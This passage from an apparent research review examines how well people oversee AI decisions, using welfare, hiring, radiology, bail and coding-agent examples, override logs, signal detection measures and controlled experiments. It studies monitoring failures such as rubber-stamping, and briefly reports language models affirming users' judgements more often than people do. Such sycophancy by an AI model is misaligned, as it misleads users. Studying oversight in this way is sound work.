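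| Friction | Slow the process down | Delays long enough for someone to notice a bad batch of refusals |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people it affects | Claimants who can reach her and understand what happened |

This helps to explain why people who argue about human oversight so often fail to address each other's points. An officer may be poor at catching errors but still valuable to claimants who want to speak to somebody. The roles can also conflict, as when an office relies on her to slow decisions down and then sets her a daily target. An organisation may also pick whichever role suits it afterwards. If its officers missed most errors, it could say that they were only ever there for accountability. Policies would be much easier to test if they named the role in advance.

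The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar view through a public inquiry. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), draws on over 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions, with witnesses including academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the Minister for AI. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee says the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. It argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one that simply reflects the system's output.

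Crick, who advises a UK government department on science but writes here in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This matters because the committee's condition covers only how the officer forms her opinion. She could read the whole file, conclude independently that a refusal was wrong, and still be unable to change it.

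The Joint Committee on Human Rights's evidence is testimony, which can show that a problem exists. For example, the committee heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. But people who write to a parliamentary inquiry usually have a concern to raise, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often reviewers fail. The committee also objects that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations could in turn blame an individual reviewer, who is even less able to prevent the harm.

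### What makes disagreement costly

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) emphasises the institution around the reviewer more than the reviewer. In Crick's summary, competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Accounts from inside organisations suggest how incentives affect oversight.

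In *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, Safahi (2026) recalls years of watching fraud and compliance queues in the payments industry. Reviewers read the first case of the morning carefully, glanced at the fortieth, and were clicking by reflex by the hundredth. Some had the power to stop a transaction but could not use it in practice, because managers judged the queue on throughput, every hold brought a complaint from someone upstream, and nobody thanked reviewers for correct stops.

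This account is one person's memory, without any figures, and the decline over a morning was probably less neat than described. It is still useful because it identifies burdens that researchers can look for elsewhere. In the welfare office, the officer might spend ten minutes writing up a change from refusal to payment, and her supervisor would see the delay that day. If she lets a wrong refusal through, the claimant goes without the payment and she may never hear about it. Even a conscientious officer could learn from this to stop disagreeing.

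*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) draws on interviews with and observations of staff at a US child welfare agency who use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. How far staff relied on the score depended on organisational pressures and incentives, their knowledge of family circumstances that the model did not capture, and their awareness that the model was predicting something different from what they were trying to decide. Such knowledge gives a worker a concrete reason to give if a manager asks why she departed from the score, which a benefits officer who knows a claim only from the AI's summary would lack.

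Disagreeing with an AI is sometimes easier than agreeing with it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied three radiology departments in a US hospital. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently took the results into account, and they worked harder to relate them to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two did not use the results in their final decisions.

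The radiologists formed their own judgement before considering the AI's result, whereas the hiring manager in the ICO's case saw a colour first and read the answers later, if at all. This may partly explain why the manager deferred and most of the radiologists did not. But the radiologists were also specialists with high professional standing, so the order of work may not be the main cause. Three departments and one fictional manager are far too few to separate the two explanations.

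People who build and run AI systems are better placed to describe the official procedure. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed practitioners for around 45 minutes each and drew a diagram of each workflow with them, producing 20 cases of AI in active use. They had expected to find three kinds of human oversight but ended up with four:

- the AI's output is final;
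- the AI's output is final under certain conditions, and otherwise a human decides;
- a human must approve the AI's output;
- a human leads the work and may use the AI's output as part of it.

The benefits officer is in the third group. People can easily overlook the second group if they ask only whether there is a human in the loop, because only some of its cases have one.

Jorgensen and colleagues explain their diagrams using a hypothetical social media platform. If the software's confidence that a post breaks the rules is high enough, it removes the post without involving anyone. It sends less certain cases to a moderator. If she thinks the post is acceptable, it stays up, but if she wants it removed, a second moderator has to check first. The procedure therefore makes removing a post slower for her than keeping it, and requires a second check on her removals but not on the software's.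 There may be good reasons for both, but a busy moderator would have some incentive to leave posts up.

A diagram can't show whether moderators respond to that incentive. The researchers in this study interviewed people who develop, deploy or maintain AI systems and asked each of them to approve the summary of their own case. An interviewee could easily leave out a shortcut that reviewers take, or not know about it.

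### Colleagues as part of oversight

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) treats colleagues as a source of the reviewer's ability, whereas most of the other accounts treat them as a source of pressure. The essay draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing, financial trading and law develops through interactions between people. If so, a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI system depends on her relationships with fellow users, developers and the people her decisions affect.

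Suppose the officer used to ask the colleague at the next desk about unusual illnesses, but stops because the AI's summary now looks complete. She misses the answer to that day's question, and over a few years both of them miss much of what they would have learned from the conversations. No single claim would reveal the change, and the officer might honestly report that she has the same training and powers as before.

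Banks supports part of this argument with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did on average. She suggests that professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism. It is uncertain whether this applies to oversight, though, because a chatbot that agrees with its user is responding to an opinion the user already has, whereas the officer's system gives a recommendation before the officer has formed an opinion. The system's main effect is more likely to be that the officer agrees with it.

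The essay contains no new data, but a welfare office could test the idea by checking whether teams that discuss difficult claims every week notice more of the AI's wrong recommendations than teams that do not. Banks's argument also complicates the Joint Committee's call for independence. A colleague's opinion is a useful check if the colleague has read the file, but if both officers have read only the AI's summary, discussing the case may make them more confident without making them more likely to be right.

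Officers who have relationships with developers can tell them which documents the system misreads and learn from them where it is weak. Banks notes that reviewers working alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias in AI-supported decisions, so someone also has to fix problems in the system's design.

### How the method affects the findings

Like practitioners' accounts, interviews and inquiries are better at showing how a process goes wrong than how often. The ICO's evidence shows that a manager can have full authority and sensible training and still leave some decisions to a score. Estimating how many managers do this would require a representative sample of employers.

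The findings also do not show whether closer human review would have led to better hiring, because the ICO looked at organisational processes and did not cover outcomes. Some candidates with red scores may have been excellent, or a careful reader might have rejected nearly all of them anyway. Employers told the ICO that the tools had brought them better candidates and improved staff retention, but they were judging systems they had chosen to buy.

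The ICO relied on volunteers, which could bias its results in either direction. Employers with something to hide had an obvious reason to stay away, so the problem may be worse among those that didn't take part. But employers who were unsure about their tools may have volunteered to get advice. Jorgensen and colleagues found participants through personal networks, research partnerships and referrals, and sent more than 80 invitations, so their 20 cases probably overrepresent people interested in AI governance.

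An inquiry that starts from complaints has the opposite bias, because it begins with cases where something has probably gone wrong. Those cases are a poor guide to how the system treats everyone else. The Dutch investigation of Uber, for example, followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua. Complaints also depend on people knowing they have something to complain about. Drivers notice when they can no longer work, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know that nobody read her answers.

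People may also answer a regulator differently from a researcher. Employers gain legally if their tools count as decision support, so their claims that managers review every candidate deserve some scepticism. An admission that managers skip the low scorers is more credible because it goes against the employer's interest. Reviewers can be more open about targets and blame with researchers who promise anonymity, but they may not notice their own habits, and could sincerely describe themselves as careful after drifting into clicking by reflex.

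Better evidence on recruitment may come in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated hiring decisions as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for that year. If national authorities ask only for written policies, they will probably read that managers review every score. They would learn more from a random sample of rejected applications, with logs showing whether anyone opened the candidate's answers before the rejection was sent.

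## Evidence from override records

An override log should record how often reviewers change an AI system's recommendations, a count that interviews and inquiries cannot supply. Counts from hospitals, courts and software companies put override rates between about 2% and 96%. Most of these counts leave out how often the AI was wrong, so nobody can tell from them whether reviewers overrule it when they should.

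### What an override log leaves out

Each recommendation that the benefits officer handles ends in one of four ways:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct decision | Wrongful override |
| **AI wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

These cells give three measures of her work:

- The catch rate is caught errors divided by the whole bottom row.
- The wrongful override rate is the share of the AI's right recommendations that she replaces with wrong decisions, or wrongful overrides divided by the whole top row.
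- The share of correct overrides is caught errors divided by the whole right-hand column.

The table applies only if her only options are to pay or refuse. If she also set the amount, she could replace one wrong figure with another, which would be an override but not a caught error.

Suppose she handles 1,000 claims and overrides the AI on 20 of them. A senior colleague re-examines those 20 and finds that she was right on 18. Her catch rate still depends on how often the AI was wrong:

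| | AI wrong on 20 claims | AI wrong on 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | 18 | 18 |
| Missed errors | 2 | 32 |
| Wrongful overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Correct acceptances | 978 | 948 |
| Share of correct overrides | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Catch rate** | **90%** | **36%** |

The override log is identical in both cases. A manager who read it would conclude that the officer has good judgement, which is true for the claims where she intervenes. But if the AI was wrong 50 times, she also signed 32 wrong decisions, which look like any other acceptance in the log.

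The checked overrides show that, compared with issuing every recommendation unread, her review removes 18 errors and adds 2. That makes 16 fewer wrong decisions, whether the AI erred 20 times or 50. If the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, a log of checked overrides can therefore support the claim that her review leads to better outcomes than no review, but it can't show that she overrules the AI whenever there is reason to.

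### Reluctance or inability

A catch rate of 36% could mean that the officer cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, or that she can but seldom acts on her doubts. The first problem might call for training and the second for a change to her targets. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate the ability to detect errors (sensitivity) from the tendency to report them (response bias).

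In this theory, the officer feels some degree of suspicion about the recommendation on every claim. Wrong recommendations tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and she overrides when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion in the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she needs strong evidence before she overrides.

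If H is the catch rate and F is the wrongful override rate, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. When the AI errs 50 times, H is 0.36 and F is 2/950, or about 0.0021. Their z-values are about −0.36 and −2.86, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 1.6. These values suggest that the officer is fairly good at spotting errors but very reluctant to override.

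Her reluctance may be reasonable. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold (c = 0), she would catch about 89% of the errors but wrongly override about 11% of the right recommendations. She would then make roughly 100 wrongful overrides and miss 5 errors, far more than the 34 wrong decisions she leaves now. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is about 1.2, which would leave 31 wrong decisions, so she has little to gain by overriding more often. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, the best threshold falls to about 0.3, where she would catch 42 of the 50 errors and make about 63 wrongful overrides.

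Overall accuracy can hide such changes. Benk (2026) points out that analysts who start confirming suspects on less evidence run a greater risk of false accusations, even if their accuracy remains high.

The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, that the officer's threshold stays the same throughout the day, and that she considers every claim. Suppose instead that she opens 40% of the files, more or less at random, and catches 90% of the errors in those. Her overall catch rate would again be 36%, and with two wrongful overrides the formulas would again give a c of 1.6. The office would think she was too reluctant to override, when she actually had no time to read most of the files.

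When overrides are rare, a few cases can also change the numbers noticeably. d′ would fall to 2.2 if there were five wrongful overrides instead of two, and it would be infinite if there were none, unless an analyst adjusted the counts.

Finally, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. This is hard when a disability is disputed and harder when the error is unfairness, for which Langer and colleagues say the analyst must first choose a standard. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a deployer's overseer would be bound by a minimum selection rate for minority groups set by the provider of hiring software. An overseer with a stricter standard would make overrides that the provider counts as mistakes. Because the standard can vary in this way, they think expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

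### The study of 32,000 scans

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses an override record to support its argument. It cites a study in which radiologists read over 32,000 scans with an AI tool's help. They rejected the tool's result about 2% of the time, and were right to do so in almost 90% of those cases.

The study, from the New York health system Northwell, covers 32,501 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Software from the company Aidoc analysed each scan and flagged likely clots, and a radiologist who could see its output made the diagnosis. The software and the radiologist agreed on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. Specialist chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in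 88.7% of them and with the AI in 11.3%, the trade site DOTmed reports.

The radiologists were right in about 580 of the roughly 650 disagreements and wrong in about 70. These figures resemble the officer's log, with a 2% override rate and about 90% of overrides correct, and they support the same modest conclusion. The radiologists made roughly 500 fewer errors than the AI would have made unchecked. DOTmed also reports that the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, so patients at Northwell benefited from having a radiologist as well as the AI.

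The catch rate cannot be calculated from these figures because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If the radiologist and the AI were both wrong on 1% of the roughly 31,850 scans where they agreed, the radiologists caught about 64% of the AI's errors. If that rate was 0.1%, they caught about 95%. The radiologists also saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI was right. A radiologist who deferred to a wrong answer would also have agreed.

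Even the share of correct overrides is less certain than it appears. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on an earlier conference presentation about the same 32,501 scans, in which the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, about twice the later figure. Different verdicts on about 75 scans would account for the change. The researchers drew a more cautious conclusion at the time than the World Economic Forum did later. They recommended a quality-control process for disagreements because the radiologist was sometimes wrong.

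A smaller study of the same condition had nearly the opposite result. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared AI output with radiologists' reports for 3,316 patients and found 95 disagreements. Two readers re-examined the scans, with further adjudication where necessary, and found that the attending radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI 23. The radiologists had also reported nine clots that weren't there, and the AI two. Replacing the AI's reading with the radiologists' in all 95 cases would have removed about 25 errors and introduced about 70. So the Northwell result does not show that doctors are usually right when they disagree with an AI, even on this one diagnosis.

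### Five years of disagreement in one hospital system

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed a similar tool for much longer. A large academic health system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the records run to August 2024. Radiologists and the AI disagreed on 3.3% of the 62,915 scans from the AI period.

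The 3.3% average combines two very different rates of disagreement. About 90% of scans had no AI flag, and radiologists accepted nearly all of those results. When the AI did flag a clot, they rejected the finding about 16% of the time. A hospital that reported only the average would make its radiologists look much more compliant with AI flags than they were.

The radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that this could be learning or automation bias, and the override rates cannot show which. If about 12% of the findings were false alarms throughout, the radiologists rejected too many at first and then improved. If about 30% were false alarms, they caught them at first but later accepted many of them.

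The researchers had no independent re-reading of the scans, so they looked at the 1,375 of 35,896 patients who had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Patients rescanned within a month are also an unusual group, so we can infer little from them about the other 96%. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the rollout, which is reassuring about the whole arrangement but does not show what the overrides contributed.

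The study's data on how radiologists used the software may be its most useful evidence for judging authority. The system recorded whether they hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who hovered on about 8% of alerts and those who hovered on about 45% both agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the low-engagement group was bypassing the tool while the high-engagement group was vetting it. If so, the two groups had the same override rate for different reasons, and only the high-engagement group was really reviewing the AI's output. Hovering is a crude measure of attention, though, since a radiologist can study the scan without touching the alert.

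### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Many US courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Judges often depart from the recommendation that comes with the score. Courts can check these decisions against defendants' later behaviour only when the defendants are released. If a judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release them, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or been arrested again.

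Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has information that the records lack. A judge may detain a defendant because of something said in court, so an analyst cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. The benefits office has a version of this problem because, if the officer wrongly changes "pay" to "refuse", the office will probably learn of it only if the claimant appeals.

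Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed much of this problem using data from a large mid-Atlantic city. Cases there were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The most lenient judges released defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, so the researchers could observe how those defendants behaved. They extrapolated from this to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges did not count as less accurate only because they were stricter. The decisions date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

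On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race.

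The judges who improved decisions and those who made them worse overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator with only the override log could not have told them apart. All the judges had real authority and used it, so the assignment claim was true for all of them, but the outcome claim was true for about one in ten.

These results depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that pretrial misconduct is the judge's only legitimate concern. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of misconduct and other methods of extrapolation. They cannot fully explain why some judges are better at this, and the review *Man and machine* (2026) describes research on why judges override AI recommendations as still at an early stage.

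Agreement between judges and risk scores is also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive measures. If a judge has already decided to detain someone and then cites a high score, the judge appears on record to have followed the algorithm, although the score may not have influenced the decision.

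### Very high and very low rates

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates for medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug, ranged from 46% to 96%. Hospitals usually treat such rates as a failure, but the paper argues that each override is valuable information because a clinician has weighed a recommendation against what she knows of the patient and preferred something else. This is true when she has weighed it, but a doctor who dismisses her fiftieth alert of the day without reading it leaves the same entry in the log, so software trained on those entries would learn from her fatigue as much as from her expertise.

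A high override rate may also mean the tool is bad. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of one vendor's software in clinical use, 52.3% of the AI's outputs conflicted completely with the radiology reports, which independent radiologists had checked, and another 31.7% conflicted partly. Radiologists would have to override such a system routinely to do their jobs.

Some of the lowest override rates come from AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are not simply deferential. When users review a plan, they can consider what they want built, whereas a permission request interrupts the work for a decision about one technical step.

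Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might well approve more than 97% of them. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one permission request altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

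This test is a seeded error, so it supplies the denominator that the approval rate lacks. If we use the 3% rejection rate among ordinary users as the wrongful override rate, the formulas give a c of about 1.5 and a d′ of about 0.8. That would make users about as reluctant to override as the benefits officer and much worse at telling good from bad. The comparison is rough because it mixes real users with paid testers who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do them badly.

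### Influence and disagreement outside the log

The scans, bail decisions and permission requests all began with a recommendation that somebody could accept or reject, but an AI system can also influence a decision before that point. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the software moved flagged scans to the top of the queue. This probably mattered little there, because alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the case, but in other settings the order of work can determine what gets any attention. The hiring managers in the ICO's inquiry who barely looked at low-scoring candidates had, in effect, let the ranking determine the outcome.

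Filtering also changes the override rate directly. Suppose the welfare office let the system pay the 500 simplest claims automatically and sent the officer only the other 500. If she made the same 20 overrides as before, her rate would double from 2% to 4%. She would appear to exercise more authority, even though she no longer reviewed half the claims.

Override records also depend on what counts as a recommendation. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how Kentucky's courts added bail recommendations to the risk predictions that judges already received. Judges' decisions changed even where the predictions had not. An override log from before the change would have been empty because there were no recommendations to override, yet judges were arguably freer then than afterwards.

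Disagreement can also go unrecorded. An officer who doubts the AI's recommendation to refuse a claim might ask the claimant for another letter and run the claim again. If the AI then recommends payment and she accepts, the log shows an agreement, even though she changed the outcome. Or she might tell the supplier that the system misreads scanned letters, which could prevent hundreds of errors without producing an override. The log may also show a disagreement when she never saw the recommendation.

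*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that organisations can usually show that an override happened but seldom what the reviewer saw or whether the decision was still reversible. The discussion offers opinions but no data. However, it sensibly suggests recording the AI's recommendation, the confidence score, the model version and the information on screen. An office has to capture these when the officer decides, because it may not be able to reconstruct them six months later.

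### Reading an override rate

The table sets out the main records. None of them comes from a benefits office.

| Record | Cases and dates | How often people departed from the AI | How researchers decided who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell (DOTmed) | 32,501 scans, reported in 2026 | About 2% | Specialists reviewed the disagreements |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | 62,915 scans, 2019–2024 | 3.3% overall; 16% of positive findings | No independent reading; some follow-up scans |
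| Angelova and colleagues | Bail decisions in one city, 2016–2020 | Frequently, and at similar rates for better and worse judges | Misconduct after release, with estimates for detained defendants |
| Medication alerts (*Learning from Disagreement*) | A systematic review of several studies | 46% to 96% | Not part of the override rate |
| Anthropic | Permission requests, reported in August 2026 | 3% | One known dangerous command per tester in a separate study |

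A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it can also mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes. If the officer's system made only two errors in 1,000 claims and she caught both, her override rate would be 0.2%. A low rate is still a good reason to look more closely, especially if reviewers have little time or the rate has dropped without any improvement in the AI.

A high override rate shows that people can change the outcome, provided their changes stand. This is evidence for part of the capacity claim, and an organisation whose reviewers have never overridden anything lacks it. But a high rate doesn't show that reviewers change the right decisions, as the example of the bail judges shows. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by reversing good recommendations.

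To learn its catch rate, an office has to examine the recommendations its reviewers accepted. In the officer's case, a colleague could decide 100 of the 980 accepted claims afresh, without seeing the AI's answer or hers. If the AI had erred 50 times, the colleague would expect to find about three missed errors in that sample. If it had erred only 20 times, the colleague would have about an 80% chance of finding none. A few days of checking would therefore usually distinguish the two cases, which further study of the 20 overrides could not do.

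## Evidence from controlled experiments

In experiments, researchers choose the cases and know the right answers, so they can measure what override logs leave out: how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they override it when it is right. They can also test the person and the AI separately. In most experiments, people decide better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. Very few experiments vary who has the final say, so there is much more evidence about AI advice than about human authority.

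### Doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what reviewers do when a system they trust starts to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who still work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

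The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had actually set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Harder recordings don't seem to explain this, because half of the participants also classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

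Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. Participants corrected 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have replaced some of its right answers with wrong ones. That share is about 10% if they caught none of the AI's errors and about 21% if they caught all of them.

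Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but did worse than unassisted people, so they failed one of the two standards at every level of reliability.

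The trial also tested a popular remedy, making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. It did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and the researchers tentatively suggest that they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. If so, a benefits officer who keeps disagreeing with her system might doubt her own judgement when the system has actually broken.

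The result in the last block comes from two groups of 24, so it may not replicate. The AI also got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, and it ended in a total failure that would be unusual in practice. Participants had no patient to examine and little other information, which made errors harder to spot than they would be in a clinic. However, they also had no other patients waiting, which may have made errors easier to spot.

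### Whether the person or the AI is stronger

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best earlier summary of such experiments, a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

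On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). That second average combines opposite results. The person and AI together outperformed both when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the pattern clearly, because it used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

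| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's recommendations to reject. To judge whether an officer's final say is likely to improve decisions, an office would therefore need to know how accurate the officer and the system each are alone.

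In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found, read and coded the studies, and the analysis will update itself as new ones appear. It already draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. The results are similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals in the two analyses overlap, so the new result is not good evidence that the loss has grown.

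The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Without that comparison, a study can show that AI helps people, but not that adding a person improves on the AI's own performance. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI, from a different family of models, check more.

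Neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Comparing a pair with the better of two scores also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, since the higher score may be partly luck. A reviewer who falls short of Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard, which is to beat both the person and the AI, could still prevent some serious errors.

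### Doctors and recruiters

Studies show that professionals both follow bad advice and reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on following bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

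Cardiologists made the opposite mistake in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which concerns a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed the severe form. The AI gave a high probability of severe stenosis to every severe case, yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate was 20.6% without it and only slightly lower with it. They worked faster and more consistently with the AI, but most of their errors were in one difficult type of case, and these persisted even though the AI had indicated the right diagnosis. With only five readers, one cardiologist who tended to disregard the AI could have affected the result considerably.

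Doctors do not always benefit from access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group, so the physicians with access to it gained little of that advantage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another randomised trial, in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model was wrong.

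In hiring, researchers have mostly asked whether reviewers correct a discriminatory system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission unit, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so they did not correct for its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

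*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) also found that biased recommendations changed people's decisions, in a study of 528 participants who screened résumés with a language model's help. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that gender fairness improved when recruiters reviewed an AI's recommendations. On the study's fairness measure, where higher is better, the recommendations scored at most 0.699 before review and 0.791 after it. Recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813, and the fairest results came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the AI's list.

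The difference may arise because a recruiter who goes on to search for herself can add people the AI overlooked, whereas the hiring manager in the ICO's case study could in effect only remove candidates. However, the recruiter study is weaker evidence about cause if recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations, because the jobs for which they did so may have differed in kind from the others.

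### Judges with and without a risk score

Some of the best field evidence comes from courts, where researchers have randomly chosen which cases come with a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment calculates scores from a defendant's age and criminal history, and a local formula turns them into a recommendation on bail and supervision.

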